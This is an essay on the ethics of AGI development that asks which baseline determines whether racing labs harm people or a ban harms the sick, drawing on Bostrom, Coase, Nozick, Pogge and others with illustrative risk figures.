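Bostrom answered that the simple model was meant to show only that life expectancy would rise under the stated assumptions, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. It leaves out distribution and the falling value of extra years, so he built other models. The commenter replied that the objection also applies to those models, with smaller percentages. For example, when the danger starts at 50% and shrinks by 5% a year, the best time to launch is when a 32% risk remains, as in the table above.

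He also gave two reasons for treating the cases differently. Some people mind unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances, and in the deal a few live for centuries while everyone else dies. And killing a random part of the population might differ morally from "allowing technological progress to continue", even if the numbers matched. The second reason probably captures what most people feel about the deal, but it relies on treating the status quo as a course of events already under way. A government that doesn't interfere allows that course to continue, whereas a firm that trains the system is making the progress itself. By Bostrom's distinction, the firm's part in the gamble looks closer to the killing than a bystander's does.

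The most common complaint is that Bostrom's analysis excludes future people. Häggström finds this very unlike Bostrom, whose earlier work on the enormous number of people who might live in the future helped found longtermism, the view that the far future matters greatly to what we should do now. Bostrom left future people to later work, but Häggström holds him responsible for choosing what to publish first. In the thread on the paper, a critic objected that existing people care about the future of humanity, so even an analysis for existing people should include it.

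Bostrom replied that he does not regard the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He gives it some weight alongside other theories in a "moral parliament", and he wanted to know what it implied. He also argued that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who might live in thousands of years. The critic accepted this but said that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to human extinction. The critic seems to be right, since a politician who neglects the climate would still be horrified to learn that no more children would ever be born.

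Even modest concern for future generations changes the result a lot. The commenter who had raised the 97% deal supposed that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. In the case where the risk of extinction starts at 50% and shrinks by 5% a year, launching after about nine years gives the longest life expectancy, 774 years. Giving up a tenth of that would allow a wait of about 22 years, which would cut the risk at launch from 32% to about 16%.

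### Killing and failing to save

Bostrom presents delay as harmful, but the investor Marc Andreessen goes further. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), he writes that any deceleration of AI will lead to deaths, and that it is "a form of murder" when people die because an AI that could have saved them was prevented from existing.

Many philosophers distinguish *doing* harm, roughly by starting or sustaining the events that lead to it, from *allowing* harm, by failing to stop events already under way. Philippa Foot illustrates the difference in *Killing and Letting Die* (1984). Rescuers are driving to save five people from a rising tide. If they hear that one man is drowning somewhere else, they may leave him and go on to the five. But if the man is trapped on the only road, they may not drive over him to reach the five. One person dies and five live in both cases. Foot explains the difference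 by saying that people have a stronger claim not to be interfered with than to be helped.

James Rachels disagreed in *Active and Passive Euthanasia* (1975). Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath for an inheritance. Jones goes to the bathroom meaning to do the same, but finds that the child has slipped and is already drowning, so he stands and watches. Jones seems just as bad as Smith, and Rachels concludes that killing is not in itself worse than letting die. His cases show that letting someone die can be as bad as murder, but not that it always is. Jones's conduct looks so bad partly because he could have saved the child with no danger to anyone, whereas nobody today can build superintelligence without endangering people.

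Bostrom and Ord mention a bias that bears on this dispute. People sometimes prefer a harmful outcome that results from doing nothing to a less harmful one that results from an act. This counts as a bias where no moral constraint on acting is at stake, and Bostrom and Ord say they leave open whether such constraints exist.

If the distinction holds, it separates people who all fail to bring AGI about. A citizen who never thought of building it at most allows the deaths it might have prevented, and she could not have prevented them herself. Firm A does more if it closes halfway to a cure, because the sick man was going to benefit from its work. But the help was A's own and was unfinished. Jeff McMahan argues in *Killing, Letting Die, and Withdrawing Aid* (1993) that someone who breaks off his own unfinished rescue usually lets the victim die rather than killing him.

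A government that forbids the work stops somebody else's rescue, so it is closer to Hanna's thief, who steals medicine on its way to a patient. Andreessen's wording fits this case best, since he writes of an AI that was prevented from existing. But the government's reason matters. A police officer who stops Foot's rescuers from driving over the trapped man does not murder the five people who then drown. If AGI endangers everyone, a ban resembles the officer's act more than the thief's. The resemblance is imperfect, because the man on the road gains nothing from the rescue, whereas Ana might live for centuries if AGI succeeds. In that respect she is more like the heart patient, and a surgeon who respects the patient's refusal doesn't kill her.

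Someone who rejects the distinction between doing and allowing must simply count deaths, and the count does not clearly favour Andreessen. Even if AGI ended all deaths on the day it arrived, a year's delay would lead to about 62 million deaths, or 0.8% of the people now alive. Bringing AGI forward by a year would kill as many people on average if it raised the chance of killing everyone by 0.8 percentage points. Ana's eight points are equivalent to about ten years of ordinary deaths, so firms that added that much risk to bring AGI forward by less than ten years would be expected to kill more people than they saved.

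## The view that no baseline is privileged

If the baseline is what would otherwise happen, the sick man's complaint about a ban has the same form as Ana's complaint about the three firms, and both can be right about the figures. One defence of the labs is that AGI, unlike the raised bridge, has no obvious default, so nothing in the facts makes Ana's comparison better than the sick man's. Work on the meaning of "harm", the economics of pollution and the logic of causation supports this view, though none of it is about AGI.

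### Harm compared with what?

The standard account compares an act with what would have happened without it. Norcross thinks every reading of "without it" gives absurd results in some cases, and he uses the stories of Bobby Knight and the hundred buttons to argue this. In *Morality by Degrees* (2020), he concludes that the word "harm" has no single comparison built into it. On his view, "A harmed X" means that A left X worse off than some alternative would have, and which alternative is meant depends on the conversation. Philosophers call this view contextualism. It treats "harm" a little like "here", which refers to different places depending on who is speaking and where.

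Norcross imagines that his father writes a will leaving him half the estate. Without a will, he would have inherited all of it, but he has been such a bad son that he deserves none of it. In a conversation about his plans for investing the whole estate, it is true to say that the will harmed him, while in a conversation about how little he deserves, it is true to say that it benefited him. Norcross thinks the basic facts are that half is less than everything and more than nothing, and that there is no further fact about whether the will really harmed him.

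If he is right, someone discussing a world in which all three firms stop can truly say that the firms are harming Ana. Someone on a hospital ward discussing cures the firms might find can truly say that a ban would harm the patients. Neither could refute the other by appealing to the meaning of "harm", so the definition of harm alone would not show that the labs harm people and a ban does not.

Accepting that no baseline is privileged would not make the two complaints equally strong. As a consequentialist, Norcross holds that our reasons for choosing one act over another depend on how much better its results are. He can condemn the agent who presses button 99 instead of button 0 without saying that she harmed the victim. Someone who stopped using the word "harm" could still find one AGI policy far worse than another.

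Norcross adds that people's moral concerns help to determine which alternative is relevant in a conversation. He finds it hard to imagine a conversation about the buttons in which that alternative wasn't button 0. But nobody loses anything if button 0 is pressed, whereas every option concerning AGI involves a loss for someone. Contextualism may therefore explain disagreements about the appropriate alternative better than it resolves them, since people will probably go on disagreeing.

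Eggleston objects that contextualism makes some very strange remarks true. Someone who called an act a harming on Monday could truly say on Tuesday, having learned nothing new about the act, that her claim had expressed a truth but the act was not a harming. To Eggleston this sounds as wrong as saying that the claim that an event happened in Colorado was true, but the event did not happen there. He also points out that everybody who uses the word "I" knows that its reference depends on who says it, whereas hardly anybody thinks that "harm" shifts in this way. Ana doesn't think so either, since she takes herself to be describing what the firms do to her, whoever is listening.

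Norcross replies that the oddity comes from confusing a sentence with what someone uses it to say. "It happened here" can be true when you say it at the scene and false when you repeat it at home. He also thinks that what a word expresses can vary with context without its users noticing. Many people once believed the standards for sacrilege were the same everywhere, and most now accept that they vary with the religion under discussion. Besides, philosophers defend so many accounts of harm that any one of them, including Eggleston's, implies that most people have misunderstood the word.

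This seems enough to show that contextualism is coherent. Another of Eggleston's cases raises a more practical worry. He adds buttons that would hurt the victim *more* than pressing nothing, and pressing button 99 now looks like a kindness. If worse options can turn a harm into a benefit, an agent can make her conduct sound better by drawing attention to worse things she might have done. Norcross answers that the extra buttons change nothing, since button 0 is still there and easy to press. But he also says that an alternative becomes appropriate partly because the speakers are focusing on it. A firm that wants to be compared with its most reckless rival therefore has a reason to keep people talking about that rival.

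Walter Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *From Contextualism to Contrastivism in Moral Theory*, thinks the most serious problem with Norcross's view is that it gives no rule for finding the appropriate alternative. In one of Norcross's cases, an agent rescues nine people from a burning building, at great risk to herself, when she could have rescued ten. Rescuing nine was good compared with rescuing eight but not compared with rescuing ten. Sinnott-Armstrong accepts both comparisons without claiming that either is the appropriate one, a position he calls contrastivism.

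A contrastivist would describe firm A's effect on Ana as a list of comparisons. A's work leaves Ana one point safer than if A closed, one point less safe than if A paused and kept its engineers, and eight points less safe than if all three firms stopped. Each comparison is true whichever alternative people are discussing. But we can't tell from the list which firm or government owes Ana a justification, so a contrastivist has to settle that by something other than the meaning of "harm".

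### Cattle and crops

In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), the economist Ronald Coase starts from a factory whose smoke bothers its neighbours. Economists usually asked how to restrain the factory, for example by taxing it or making it pay for the damage. Coase thought this obscured the harm that restraining the factory does to its owner. He therefore calls the problem reciprocal. The question is whether to let A harm B or let B harm A, and the aim is "to avoid the more serious harm".

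Coase's main example is a rancher whose cattle stray onto a farmer's land and eat the crops. The crop sells for $1 a ton, and fencing the land would cost $9 a year.

| Steers in the herd | Crops lost per year | Loss added by the last steer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | $1 |
| 2 | $3 | $2 |
| 3 | $6 | $3 |
| 4 | $10 | $4 |

Suppose the law makes the rancher pay for the damage. A third steer then costs him an extra $3 a year, so he keeps it only if it earns him more than that after his other costs. If the law instead lets his cattle wander freely, the farmer would pay him up to $3 to give up the third steer, and he forgoes that money if he keeps it. The steer therefore costs him $3 under either law. In both cases he keeps it if it earns him $4 and gets rid of it if it earns him $2. The law determines which man is richer, but not the size of the herd.

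Coase admits that a starting herd of three is arbitrary. If the farmer expected four steers, he would fence his land for $9 rather than lose $10 of crops. He would therefore pay up to $3 to get the herd down to three, $6 for two, $8 for one and $9 for none. The total he would pay has changed, but the step from three steers to two is still worth $3. A different baseline changes how much one side can demand from the other without changing what each steer costs. Coase concedes that the rancher might keep extra cattle for a while to get a bigger payment. An AI firm could similarly threaten to speed up unless it were paid to slow down.

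Sometimes the best solution is for the victim to give way. Suppose a crop worth $12 costs $10 to grow, and the cattle would destroy $3 of it. If the rancher has to pay for the damage, he would give the farmer anything under $3 not to plant, and the farmer, who makes $2 from the crop, would accept anything over $2.

Coase applies the same reasoning to causation. In *Bryant v. Lefever*, an English case of the 1870s, a man's neighbours rebuilt their house with a higher wall and stacked timber on its roof. His chimneys then began to fill his house with smoke. A jury awarded him £40, but the appeal judges held that he had caused the nuisance himself by lighting fires. Coase says that both sides caused it, because the smoke problem required both the wall and the fires. The judges' view is correct only if we take the wall as given, which they did because they had decided that the neighbours had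 a right to build it.

Harm is reciprocal in the case of AGI too. Ana would not face the eight-point danger without the firms, and the sick man would not lose his cure without the ban. A government that protects one of them takes something from the other, so an option cannot be ruled out just because it harms somebody. But reciprocal harms can be very unequal. A man who may not burn his rubbish beside a hospital is also harmed, though only by having to take it to the dump. Coase's method requires us to find out how large each harm is, which for AGI means estimating the danger and the benefits.

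Coase still thinks rights matter. Without settled rights, he says, the rancher and the farmer would have nothing to bargain over. The herd stays the same size under both laws only if bargaining costs nothing, an assumption he calls "very unrealistic". People have to find one another, agree on terms and check that everyone keeps to them. When that costs more than a bargain would gain, the initial legal allocation of rights stays in place and affects what people produce.

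Eight billion people can't negotiate with three firms. The public can hardly pool its money to buy out firms that have a right to build, and the firms can hardly buy everyone's consent if the public has a right to be free of the danger. Whoever has the right at the start will probably keep it. So on Coase's own reasoning, the choice of default matters far more for AGI than in his example of a rancher and a farmer, who can bargain over stray cattle.

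The choice of baseline would matter even if bargaining were free. Ana cannot pay more than she owns to avoid a risk of death, but she can ask any price for accepting it, or refuse. Coase measures only the market value of what people produce and leaves fairness aside. He says the choice between social arrangements should consider more than this, and he agrees with the economist Frank Knight that such problems end in questions of aesthetics and morals. He advises starting from something close to the existing situation rather than an ideal world, but only as a way to predict what a policy will do, and this gives the existing situation no moral standing.

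An obvious objection is that the rancher's cattle enter the farmer's field, while the farmer's crops stay where they are. Similarly, a dangerous AI would reach Ana, who has not gone near a laboratory. Coase's cases partly answer this objection by showing that who crossed a boundary is an unreliable guide to who did wrong. In *Bryant*, the jury thought the neighbours had wronged the man even though they sent nothing across the boundary and the smoke was his own. Coase also mentions a Florida building that cast its shadow over a hotel's swimming pool.

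But an unreliable guide can still be useful, and most people think it matters that somebody else's cattle are eating the farmer's crops on his own land. They are assuming that the land is his. If Ana's life is hers in a similar way, she has an answer to the symmetry, but it comes from a theory of rights, such as Robert Nozick's, and not from the facts about who affects whom.

### A default that somebody has to supply

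Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, wanted a definition precise enough for autonomous systems such as self-driving cars, which have no informal understanding of harm to fall back on. They give each outcome a *utility*, a number from 0 to 1 for how good it is for the person concerned. They also assume a *default utility*, which is the level to compare with. An act harms someone if it meets two conditions:

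1. The person's actual utility is below the default.
2. For some alternative act, doing the actual act *rather than* the alternative caused this outcome rather than one with a higher utility.

It *strictly* harms her if it also meets a third:

3. The alternative would not in fact have left her with a lower utility.

The first condition separates harming people from failing to benefit them. Batman doesn't harm Robin by keeping the golf clubs, because Robin is no worse off than in the default, where he has none.

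The second deals with preemption. Suppose Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before being hit by a cannonball that would have killed him anyway. Without the heart attack he would still have died, but the test that Beckers and colleagues use lets us hold some actual facts fixed. If we hold fixed that the cannonball did not kill Batman and remove the heart attack, he lives, so the heart attack caused his death.

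The third condition covers acts that prevent something worse. Suppose Bob is slightly injured when his self-driving car swerves into a safety fence to avoid a stationary car. His utility is 0.5. It would have been 0 if his car had hit the other car, and 1 if he had escaped unhurt. If the default is that he is unhurt, swerving harms him because hitting the fence injured him, but it doesn't strictly harm him because not swerving would have been worse. The manufacturer can therefore admit the harm and argue that the car was justified. Bob replies that the car could have alerted him and that he would have steered around the obstacle. If he is right, and alerting him counts as one of the car's options, swerving strictly harmed him.

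In their clearest example of the default at work, Batman thinks of tipping his waiter but keeps the money. The waiter's utility is 0.2 with the tip and 0 without it. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips, a reasonable default is 0.2. Batman strictly harmed the waiter there, because keeping the money left the waiter below the default and tipping would have been better for him. In a European country where nobody expects a tip, the default is 0. The waiter isn't below it, so Batman hasn't harmed him. In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), the same three researchers measure harm from the default or from the better outcome, whichever is lower. If Batman had nearly left an extravagant tip that would have raised the waiter's utility to 0.5, the harm to the American waiter would still be 0.2.

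In the AGI case, let utility be a person's chance of surviving the next twenty years. If we ignore every risk to Ana except an AI catastrophe, she has a 90% chance if the firms carry on and a 98% chance if all three stop. Suppose the sick man has a 30% chance if they carry on, with the risk of catastrophe included, and a 5% chance if they stop.

| Where the defaults come from | Default for Ana | Default for the sick man | Does building harm Ana? | Does a ban harm the sick man? |
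|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three firms stop | 98% | 5% | yes | no |
| All three carry on | 90% | 30% | no | yes |

The firms and the illness are the same in both rows. The definition also allows Ana's default to come from one row and the sick man's from the other. If hers is 98% and his is 30%, building harms her and a ban harms him, which is close to the claim that every option concerning AGI imposes on somebody. But neither option gives both of them their defaults, so anyone who makes the claim has to explain why both are entitled to those defaults.

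The complaints in the table have the same form but differ in size. The ban lowers the sick man's chance of survival by 25 points, while building lowers Ana's by only eight. But there may be far more people like Ana. If everyone were like one or the other, and we simply added up their chances, about a quarter of humanity would have to be like him for a ban to cause as many deaths as building. Beckers and colleagues argue that simply adding up harms is not always right, so this calculation needs a defence.

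The dispute between Ana and firm A is like Bob's case. Suppose Ana's default chance of survival is 98%. Suppose also that A's closing would raise her chance to 92% if B and C didn't change, but would actually lower it to 89%. By carrying on, A then harms her but doesn't strictly harm her, and A can argue that closing would have been worse. But if A could pause and keep its engineers, her chance would be 91%, so carrying on strictly harms her. The result depends on which options the modeller includes as well as on the default.

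Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) object in *Counterfactual harm* that under this definition no act can harm a person who ends up at or above the default. In their example, Alice robs Bob and Eve gives him the same amount. Bob ends up with as much as he would have had without either act, so if that is his default, the definition implies that the robbery hasn't harmed him. A default high enough to count the theft as harm would depend on how much Alice stole, and they think a default should be independent of her act. The definition could clear an AI firm in the same way. If the firm's systems added eight points to Ana's risk of dying in a catastrophe while its medicines took eight points off her risk of dying of disease, she would end up at her default, and the dangerous systems would not count as having harmed her.

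Richens and colleagues use a default *act* instead of a default utility. Beckers and colleagues reply that this has its own problems. A doctor prescribes the usual medicine and the patient has a rare and terrible reaction. If prescribing the usual medicine is the default act, their account implies that the doctor hasn't harmed the patient, although he plainly has. The robbery case is a good reason to doubt that one number can represent everything a person is entitled to. But it doesn't support doing without defaults, because both groups need one and neither derives it from the causal facts.

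One could still object that a definition that leaves the default unspecified will produce any verdict its user wants. Beckers and colleagues regard leaving it unspecified as an advantage. People who disagree about whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by ending her life may agree on every fact about the case, and the definition shows that they disagree about the default.

They offer no general recipe for choosing a baseline, but they don't treat all choices as equally good. If Batman is a professional golfer who has bought Robin, his caddy of many years, new clubs at the start of every season, they find it plausible that Robin's default includes the clubs and that Batman harms him by withholding them. A history of dealings between two people can support one default over another. The sick man's complaint against a ban would be stronger if somebody had promised him the cure, but Ana's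 complaint against the firms doesn't depend on a promise that they would leave her alone.

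## Defaults set by rights, justice or consent

If Ana already has a right that others not endanger her, her complaint doesn't depend on a promise. Philosophers who take this approach first ask what people are entitled to, then use the answer to choose the baseline. Coase's rancher and farmer also needed their rights settled before they had anything to bargain over.

### The only water hole in the desert

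In *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, Robert Nozick (1974) asks how a person can come to own something that nobody owned before. His answer includes a condition from John Locke. Taking the thing gives her a permanent right to it only if others, who can no longer use it freely, are no worse off than if it had stayed unowned. If they would be worse off, she can still gain the right by compensating them.

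Nozick argues that nobody may take the only water hole in a desert and charge what he likes for a drink. Nor may the owner of one water hole among several charge what he likes if all the others dry up, though Nozick thinks the case would be different if the owner's had survived because of special precautions he took. Nozick also argues that the owner of the only island in an area may not order a shipwrecked sailor off it as a trespasser.

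Nozick's test does not count losses from competition. If you sell tables and I open a rival workshop, I may ruin you without worsening your situation in the relevant sense. A translator who loses her work to an AI system would therefore have no complaint under his rule. He also expects free markets to pass the test almost always, because he thinks private property makes people so much richer that only a catastrophe, or something like the desert island, could leave anyone below the baseline.

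Nozick was writing about land, water and chemicals. A firm that trains a model need not take the whole supply of anything, but it does take control of whether and when the world gets AGI, which nobody controlled before. If we apply his test to that control, we compare Ana's safety with what it would be if nobody built AGI. She is eight points less safe, so the firms fail the test unless they compensate her. They can't do that after a catastrophe that has killed everyone, so they would have to compensate her in advance, perhaps with medicines that cut her other risks of death by at least as much.

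On Nozick's view, the sick man is entitled to much less. Nozick imagines a medical researcher who makes a new drug from easily available chemicals and will sell it only on his own terms. The researcher worsens nobody's situation, because others can still easily get the same chemicals. By this reasoning, firm A could keep a cure to itself, or close before finding one, without taking anything from the sick man. G. A. Cohen, in *Nozick on Appropriation*, describes the principle behind such judgments as the foundation of libertarianism. It holds that each person owns herself and her powers, so others may force her not to harm people but never to help them.

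Self-ownership gives a reason to treat Ana's loss and the sick man's differently, which the facts about who affects whom could not. She wants to keep a life that is already hers, while he wants the benefit of other people's work. But Nozick also holds that people who forbid a risky activity for their own safety must compensate those they stop for the disadvantages this causes them. This duty is owed only to the people stopped, so if a government closed the three firms, the firms might have a claim to compensation but the sick man would not.

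Nozick applies a version of "someone else will build it" to patents. An inventor's patent takes nothing from people who would not have had the invention without him. But someone else would probably have invented it eventually, and from then on the patent leaves others worse off than they would have been. Nozick therefore suggests that patents should expire after roughly the time independent discovery would have taken.

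This affects which benefits a lab can take credit for. Suppose that without A, B or C would have built AGI five years later. A can then take credit for cures arriving five years earlier, but not for the cures themselves. If a firm answers Ana's complaint about the danger by saying that its rivals would have built AGI anyway, it must make the same assumption when it lists the benefits.

### Unowned, shared or taken by somebody else

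Cohen objects mainly that Nozick's test compares private ownership with only one alternative. Suppose Ada and Ben farm a valley that nobody owns, and each harvests 10 sacks of grain a year. Ada then fences the whole valley, organises the work better and pays Ben 11 sacks for his labour, keeping 29 for herself. Ben has more grain than before, so Ada passes the test. But if the two of them had owned the valley together, Ada would have needed Ben's agreement, and he might have held out for 20 sacks. If Ben had fenced the valley first and organised the work equally well, he would have the 29 sacks.

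Cohen sees no good reason to treat the unowned valley as the only fair comparison. He notes that somebody once took every piece of private property when no one privately owned it, and we can ask why this wasn't a theft of what people should have held in common. He also complains that libertarians, who prize being in charge of one's own life, overlook how much people care about power, such as Ben's loss of it when he goes from working as he pleases to taking orders from Ada.

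Philosophers who accept some of this have drawn opposite conclusions. *You Own Yourself and Nothing Else* uses as its baseline the closest possible world in which the person taking the resource did not exist, and concludes that nobody has ever come to own a natural resource. *Self-Ownership, World-Ownership, and Initial Acquisition*, a libertarian reply to Cohen, accepts his argument that Nozick's condition is impossible to satisfy and defends Jan Narveson's view, which drops the condition. It also argues against joint ownership, on the grounds that if people may use nothing without everyone's agreement, owning yourself means very little, because you would own your hands but could not pick an apple without their permission.

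Narveson's view drops Nozick's condition and lets people take unowned things freely, but it would not justify a lab in risking Ana's life, because her life is not unowned.

Cohen's three comparisons carry over to AGI as cases where nobody builds it, everybody decides about it together, or another firm builds it. The table adds a joint project to the earlier example. People worldwide agree to this project, which is slower and more careful than the race. The new figures are invented, like the earlier ones.

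| What happens | Ana's chance of surviving | The sick man's chance of surviving |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C all carry on | 90% | 30% |
| Nobody builds AGI | 98% | 5% |
| Everyone decides together on a slower project | 96% | 20% |
| Only B and C build it | 89% | 29% |

Compared with B and C continuing without it, A leaves Ana and the sick man one point safer each and easily passes Nozick's test. Compared with nobody building AGI, A and its rivals leave Ana eight points worse off and the sick man 25 points better off. Compared with the joint project, they leave her six points worse off and him ten points better off. Nozick would choose the baseline in which nobody builds AGI, since it is the closest one here to leaving something unowned. A's managers would prefer to be judged against B and C. But that is like Ada telling Ben that somebody else was about to fence the valley, which may be true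 but doesn't show that she was entitled to it.

The comparison also matters if everything goes well. Suppose A builds a safe AGI, keeps nearly all the wealth and power it brings, and leaves Ana slightly richer than she would have been without it. By Nozick's test she has no complaint. If the decision about AGI belonged to everyone, she could have asked for a share of the wealth and a say in how A uses the power.

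### Better off than before, and still harmed

Cohen's question about Ben's 11 sacks also arises on a global scale. In *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002), the philosopher Thomas Pogge argued that rich countries not only fail to help the world's poor but harm them by imposing economic rules that keep them poor. Mathias Risse replied in *Do We Owe the Global Poor Assistance or Rectification?* (2005) that whether rich countries harm the poor depends on the benchmark, and considered three.

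Compared with the past, the global order of states and institutions such as the World Bank seems to have helped greatly. The share of people living on less than the equivalent of a dollar a day fell from 75% in 1820 to slightly more than 20% when Risse wrote. Life expectancy in developing countries rose from 44 to 64 years in the second half of the twentieth century. Risse admits that the starting date matters, since Sub-Saharan Africa had made progress over 200 years but not over the previous twenty.

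His second benchmark is a world that Europeans never conquered. Risse thinks we must plead "complete ignorance" about that world, because so much would have depended on the choices of people who were never born. Researchers can estimate how Poland would have developed outside the European Union by looking at similar countries, but they have no second world to compare with this one. The third benchmark is an imaginary state of nature with a fair distribution of resources. It can show that things are not as they should be, but not who is to blame. Risse concludes that only the comparison with the past is usable, and that by this standard the global order has benefited the poor.

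The same limit applies to AI. The question of what would happen if A alone closed is like the one about Poland, while the question of what the world would be like if nobody had ever founded a frontier lab is closer to the one about European conquest, though it goes back decades instead of centuries.

Pogge's reply, *Severe Poverty as a Violation of Negative Duties* (2005), uses this scepticism to support his own argument. If nobody can know how the poor would have fared without the conquest, then the rich can't defend themselves by claiming that the poor would have been just as badly off. The same reply applies to an AI firm that makes confident claims about how the world would be without it.

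Pogge proposes a fourth baseline, on which the rich harm the poor insofar as the poor are worse off than anyone would be if the global order were just. Because people disagree about justice, he uses a minimal standard: an order is unjust if it leaves human rights unfulfilled when another feasible order would fulfil them. He defends this by imagining a world with our distribution of wealth whose inhabitants have only just come into existence. In that world, the poor's claim to the extra 1% of global output that they need for basic necessities would plainly be stronger than the claim of the powerful to 80% instead of 79%. Anyone who denies that the same is true in the real world must think that its history makes a difference.

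Pogge tests that thought with American slavery in 1845. Even if the proportion of slaves in the population had been shrinking, their food had been getting better, and whipping and the splitting of families had become less common, a slave's claim to be free would have been no weaker. Risse had anticipated a similar objection about the Jim Crow segregation laws that followed slavery. He replied that those laws gave black Americans an inferior status within a single society and had identifiable perpetrators. Pogge answers that the world economy is now a single society too, and that the people who shape its rules are also identifiable. The global poor have no inferior legal status, but he doubts that this matters much. If anyone could fall into slavery by failing to repay a debt, slavery would not become acceptable just because slaves' lives were improving.

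Suppose the three firms' work has raised average incomes by a fifth and Ana's risk from 1% to 10%. Statistics of the kind Risse relies on, such as income and life expectancy, would improve every year until the catastrophe. To count Ana's danger, someone using his method would have to include people's prospects, then weigh nine percentage points of risk against the extra income. Risse might also have to treat the labs more harshly than the global order, because the people who run them are easy to identify.

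On Pogge's approach, Ana's extra income doesn't answer her complaint, because what matters is whether a feasible arrangement would have brought the benefits with less danger. If the joint project would have cut her risk to 4%, the present race exposes her to six percentage points of avoidable risk. Pogge also argues that the world's growing wealth makes poverty easier to avoid, and so harder to excuse. By the same reasoning, the more money AI brings in, the weaker the excuse that safety costs too much. His complaint is against everyone who imposes an unjust order, so it would apply to governments that allow the race as well as the firms that run it.

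Pogge says that institutions must give people *secure* access to what their rights protect. On this view, a danger could leave a human right unfulfilled even before it strikes, because the life of a person with a 10% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe is not very secure.

### Fair rules or good results

Pogge's baseline is only as clear as his idea of a just order. Alan Patten, in *Should We Stop Thinking about Poverty in Terms of Helping the Poor?*, finds that this idea could mean two things. A just order might have fair rules, such as equal treatment in trade, whatever results they produce. Or it might be one in which nobody needlessly falls below a minimum standard of living.

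Patten illustrates the first with invented figures. If 18 million people a year die of causes related to poverty, and two million would still die under fair rules, then the present rules cause 16 million of those deaths. He finds this a natural use of the word "harm", but doubts that fair international rules would save nearly that many people, because governments can fail their own poorest citizens under any rules. Anyone who would still be poor under fair rules would not count as a victim of the rich countries.

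Under the second idea, rich countries harm the poor whenever they could set up an arrangement that would lift everyone above the minimum but don't. Patten objects that this merely relabels a duty to help as a duty not to harm. He adds that it can be unfair to the rich countries. If a poor country's own wealthy citizens could end its poverty through domestic reforms but refuse, it seems odd to say that foreigners harm the poor there merely because these citizens won't do their share.

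The two ideas of justice also lead to different conclusions about AGI. If a just order is one with fair rules, and a fair worldwide vote approved the race, Ana would have no complaint even at 10%. If it is one in which nobody faces avoidable danger, she could still complain that a safer arrangement was available. But then the sick man could also complain about a permanent ban, which would harm him if some feasible project would have saved him at little risk to others. This would explain how both could be entitled to a high default at once, but only if such a project is feasible, which nobody has yet shown. Firm A could also make a protest like the rich countries', that people blame it for dangers governments should have regulated.

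Steven Daskal (2013), in *Confining Pogge's Analysis of Global Poverty to Genuinely Negative Duties*, offers a way to distinguish the two complaints. He compares a duty not to take part in institutions that kill with a duty not to take part in institutions that fail to rescue. Both are duties to avoid something, but he argues that the second rests on the ordinary duty to rescue people, so it is weaker than the first if the duty to rescue is weaker than the duty not to kill. A race that endangers Ana falls under the first duty. An international agreement under which nobody develops AGI, and so nobody finds the cure, looks more like a failure to rescue. This won't persuade people who think that killing is no worse than letting die. For everyone else, it gives Ana the stronger complaint even where a just order would have protected them both.

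### When duty decides what counts as harm

Pogge derives harm from injustice, and what Immerman calls the moral minimum account does the same for single acts. On this account, an act harms someone if and only if it leaves her worse off than if the agent had done his duty and no more. Bobby Knight's duty was at least to leave Phil alone, and Phil would have been better off if Knight had nodded calmly and walked on, so the choking harmed him.

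The moral minimum account also handles neglect well. Suppose a man neglects his dog but would otherwise have abused it. The standard counterfactual account implies that the neglect benefits the dog. The moral minimum account counts the neglect as a harm, because it compares the dog's life with the one it would have had with a dutiful owner. Similarly, if a firm has a duty to check how people use a model it has released, the account may count its failure to do so as harming the people who suffer as a result.

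Immerman rejects the account because of a case he calls Dog Attack. An angry dog runs at him and his small child, and the only way to stop it is to throw a rock, which injures its shoulder. As a parent he was obliged to throw the rock, so he did the moral minimum, and the account implies that he did not harm the dog. He thinks he obviously did. People can also help someone while failing in their duty, as when a man promises his wife to do something nice for her parents and does slightly less. Immerman concludes that a good account must keep harm and obligation separate. A police officer who answers a complaint with "I was just doing what I was supposed to" is offering an excuse, and does not sound as if he is denying that he hurt anyone. Immerman also suggests that the dog's neglectful owner does something very wrong without harming the dog.

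For AGI, the moral minimum account would let each side dismiss the other's complaint by definition. If A ought to carry on because Ana's risk would otherwise rise to 11%, then carrying on is the moral minimum and cannot harm her. If a government ought to close all three firms, then the ban doesn't harm the sick man, even though his chance of survival falls from 30% to 5%. That conclusion is absurd, and it is better to say that the ban harms him but that the government may have a good enough reason for it.

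Someone who thinks a world without frontier labs is the privileged default can accept this. She can grant that a ban harms some people, just as Immerman can grant that the rock hurt the dog. She claims that the firms had to justify endangering Ana before they began, and that the danger they created justifies stopping them. But she can't establish the default by defining harm in terms of duty. If building is wrong because it harms Ana, and it harms her only because the firms had a duty not to build, the argument is circular.

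### What happens when people refuse

Relying on consent would let the people affected decide, instead of leaving these disputes to philosophers, but it faces a dilemma that Häggström attributes to Hansson. Giving everyone a veto forbids any project that affects many people, and any weaker rule "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". According to Häggström, the closest parallel that writers on consent have discussed is geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, which would also affect virtually everyone.

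The first half of the dilemma assumes that a project can't go ahead if anyone refuses permission. But governments could instead ask everyone's permission to *close* the three firms, and give everyone a veto over that. The sick man could then keep the firms open by himself, and Ana would face the danger because he refused. Every rule about consent needs a default, which is what happens when people don't consent.

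Requiring less than unanimity does not solve the problem. Suppose 60% of the world's people want the firms to carry on and 40% want them closed.

| Question | Approval needed | Share in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May the firms carry on? | everyone | 60% | firms close |
| May governments close them? | everyone | 40% | firms carry on |
| May the firms carry on? | two thirds | 60% | firms close |
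| May governments close them? | two thirds | 40% | firms carry on |
| Either question | more than half | 60% or 40% | firms carry on |

Opinions are the same in every row. If the rule requires more than a simple majority, the result can depend on which side has to ask for approval. A simple majority gives the same result either way, but it leaves the 40% exposed to a danger they voted against, which is the second half of Hansson's dilemma.

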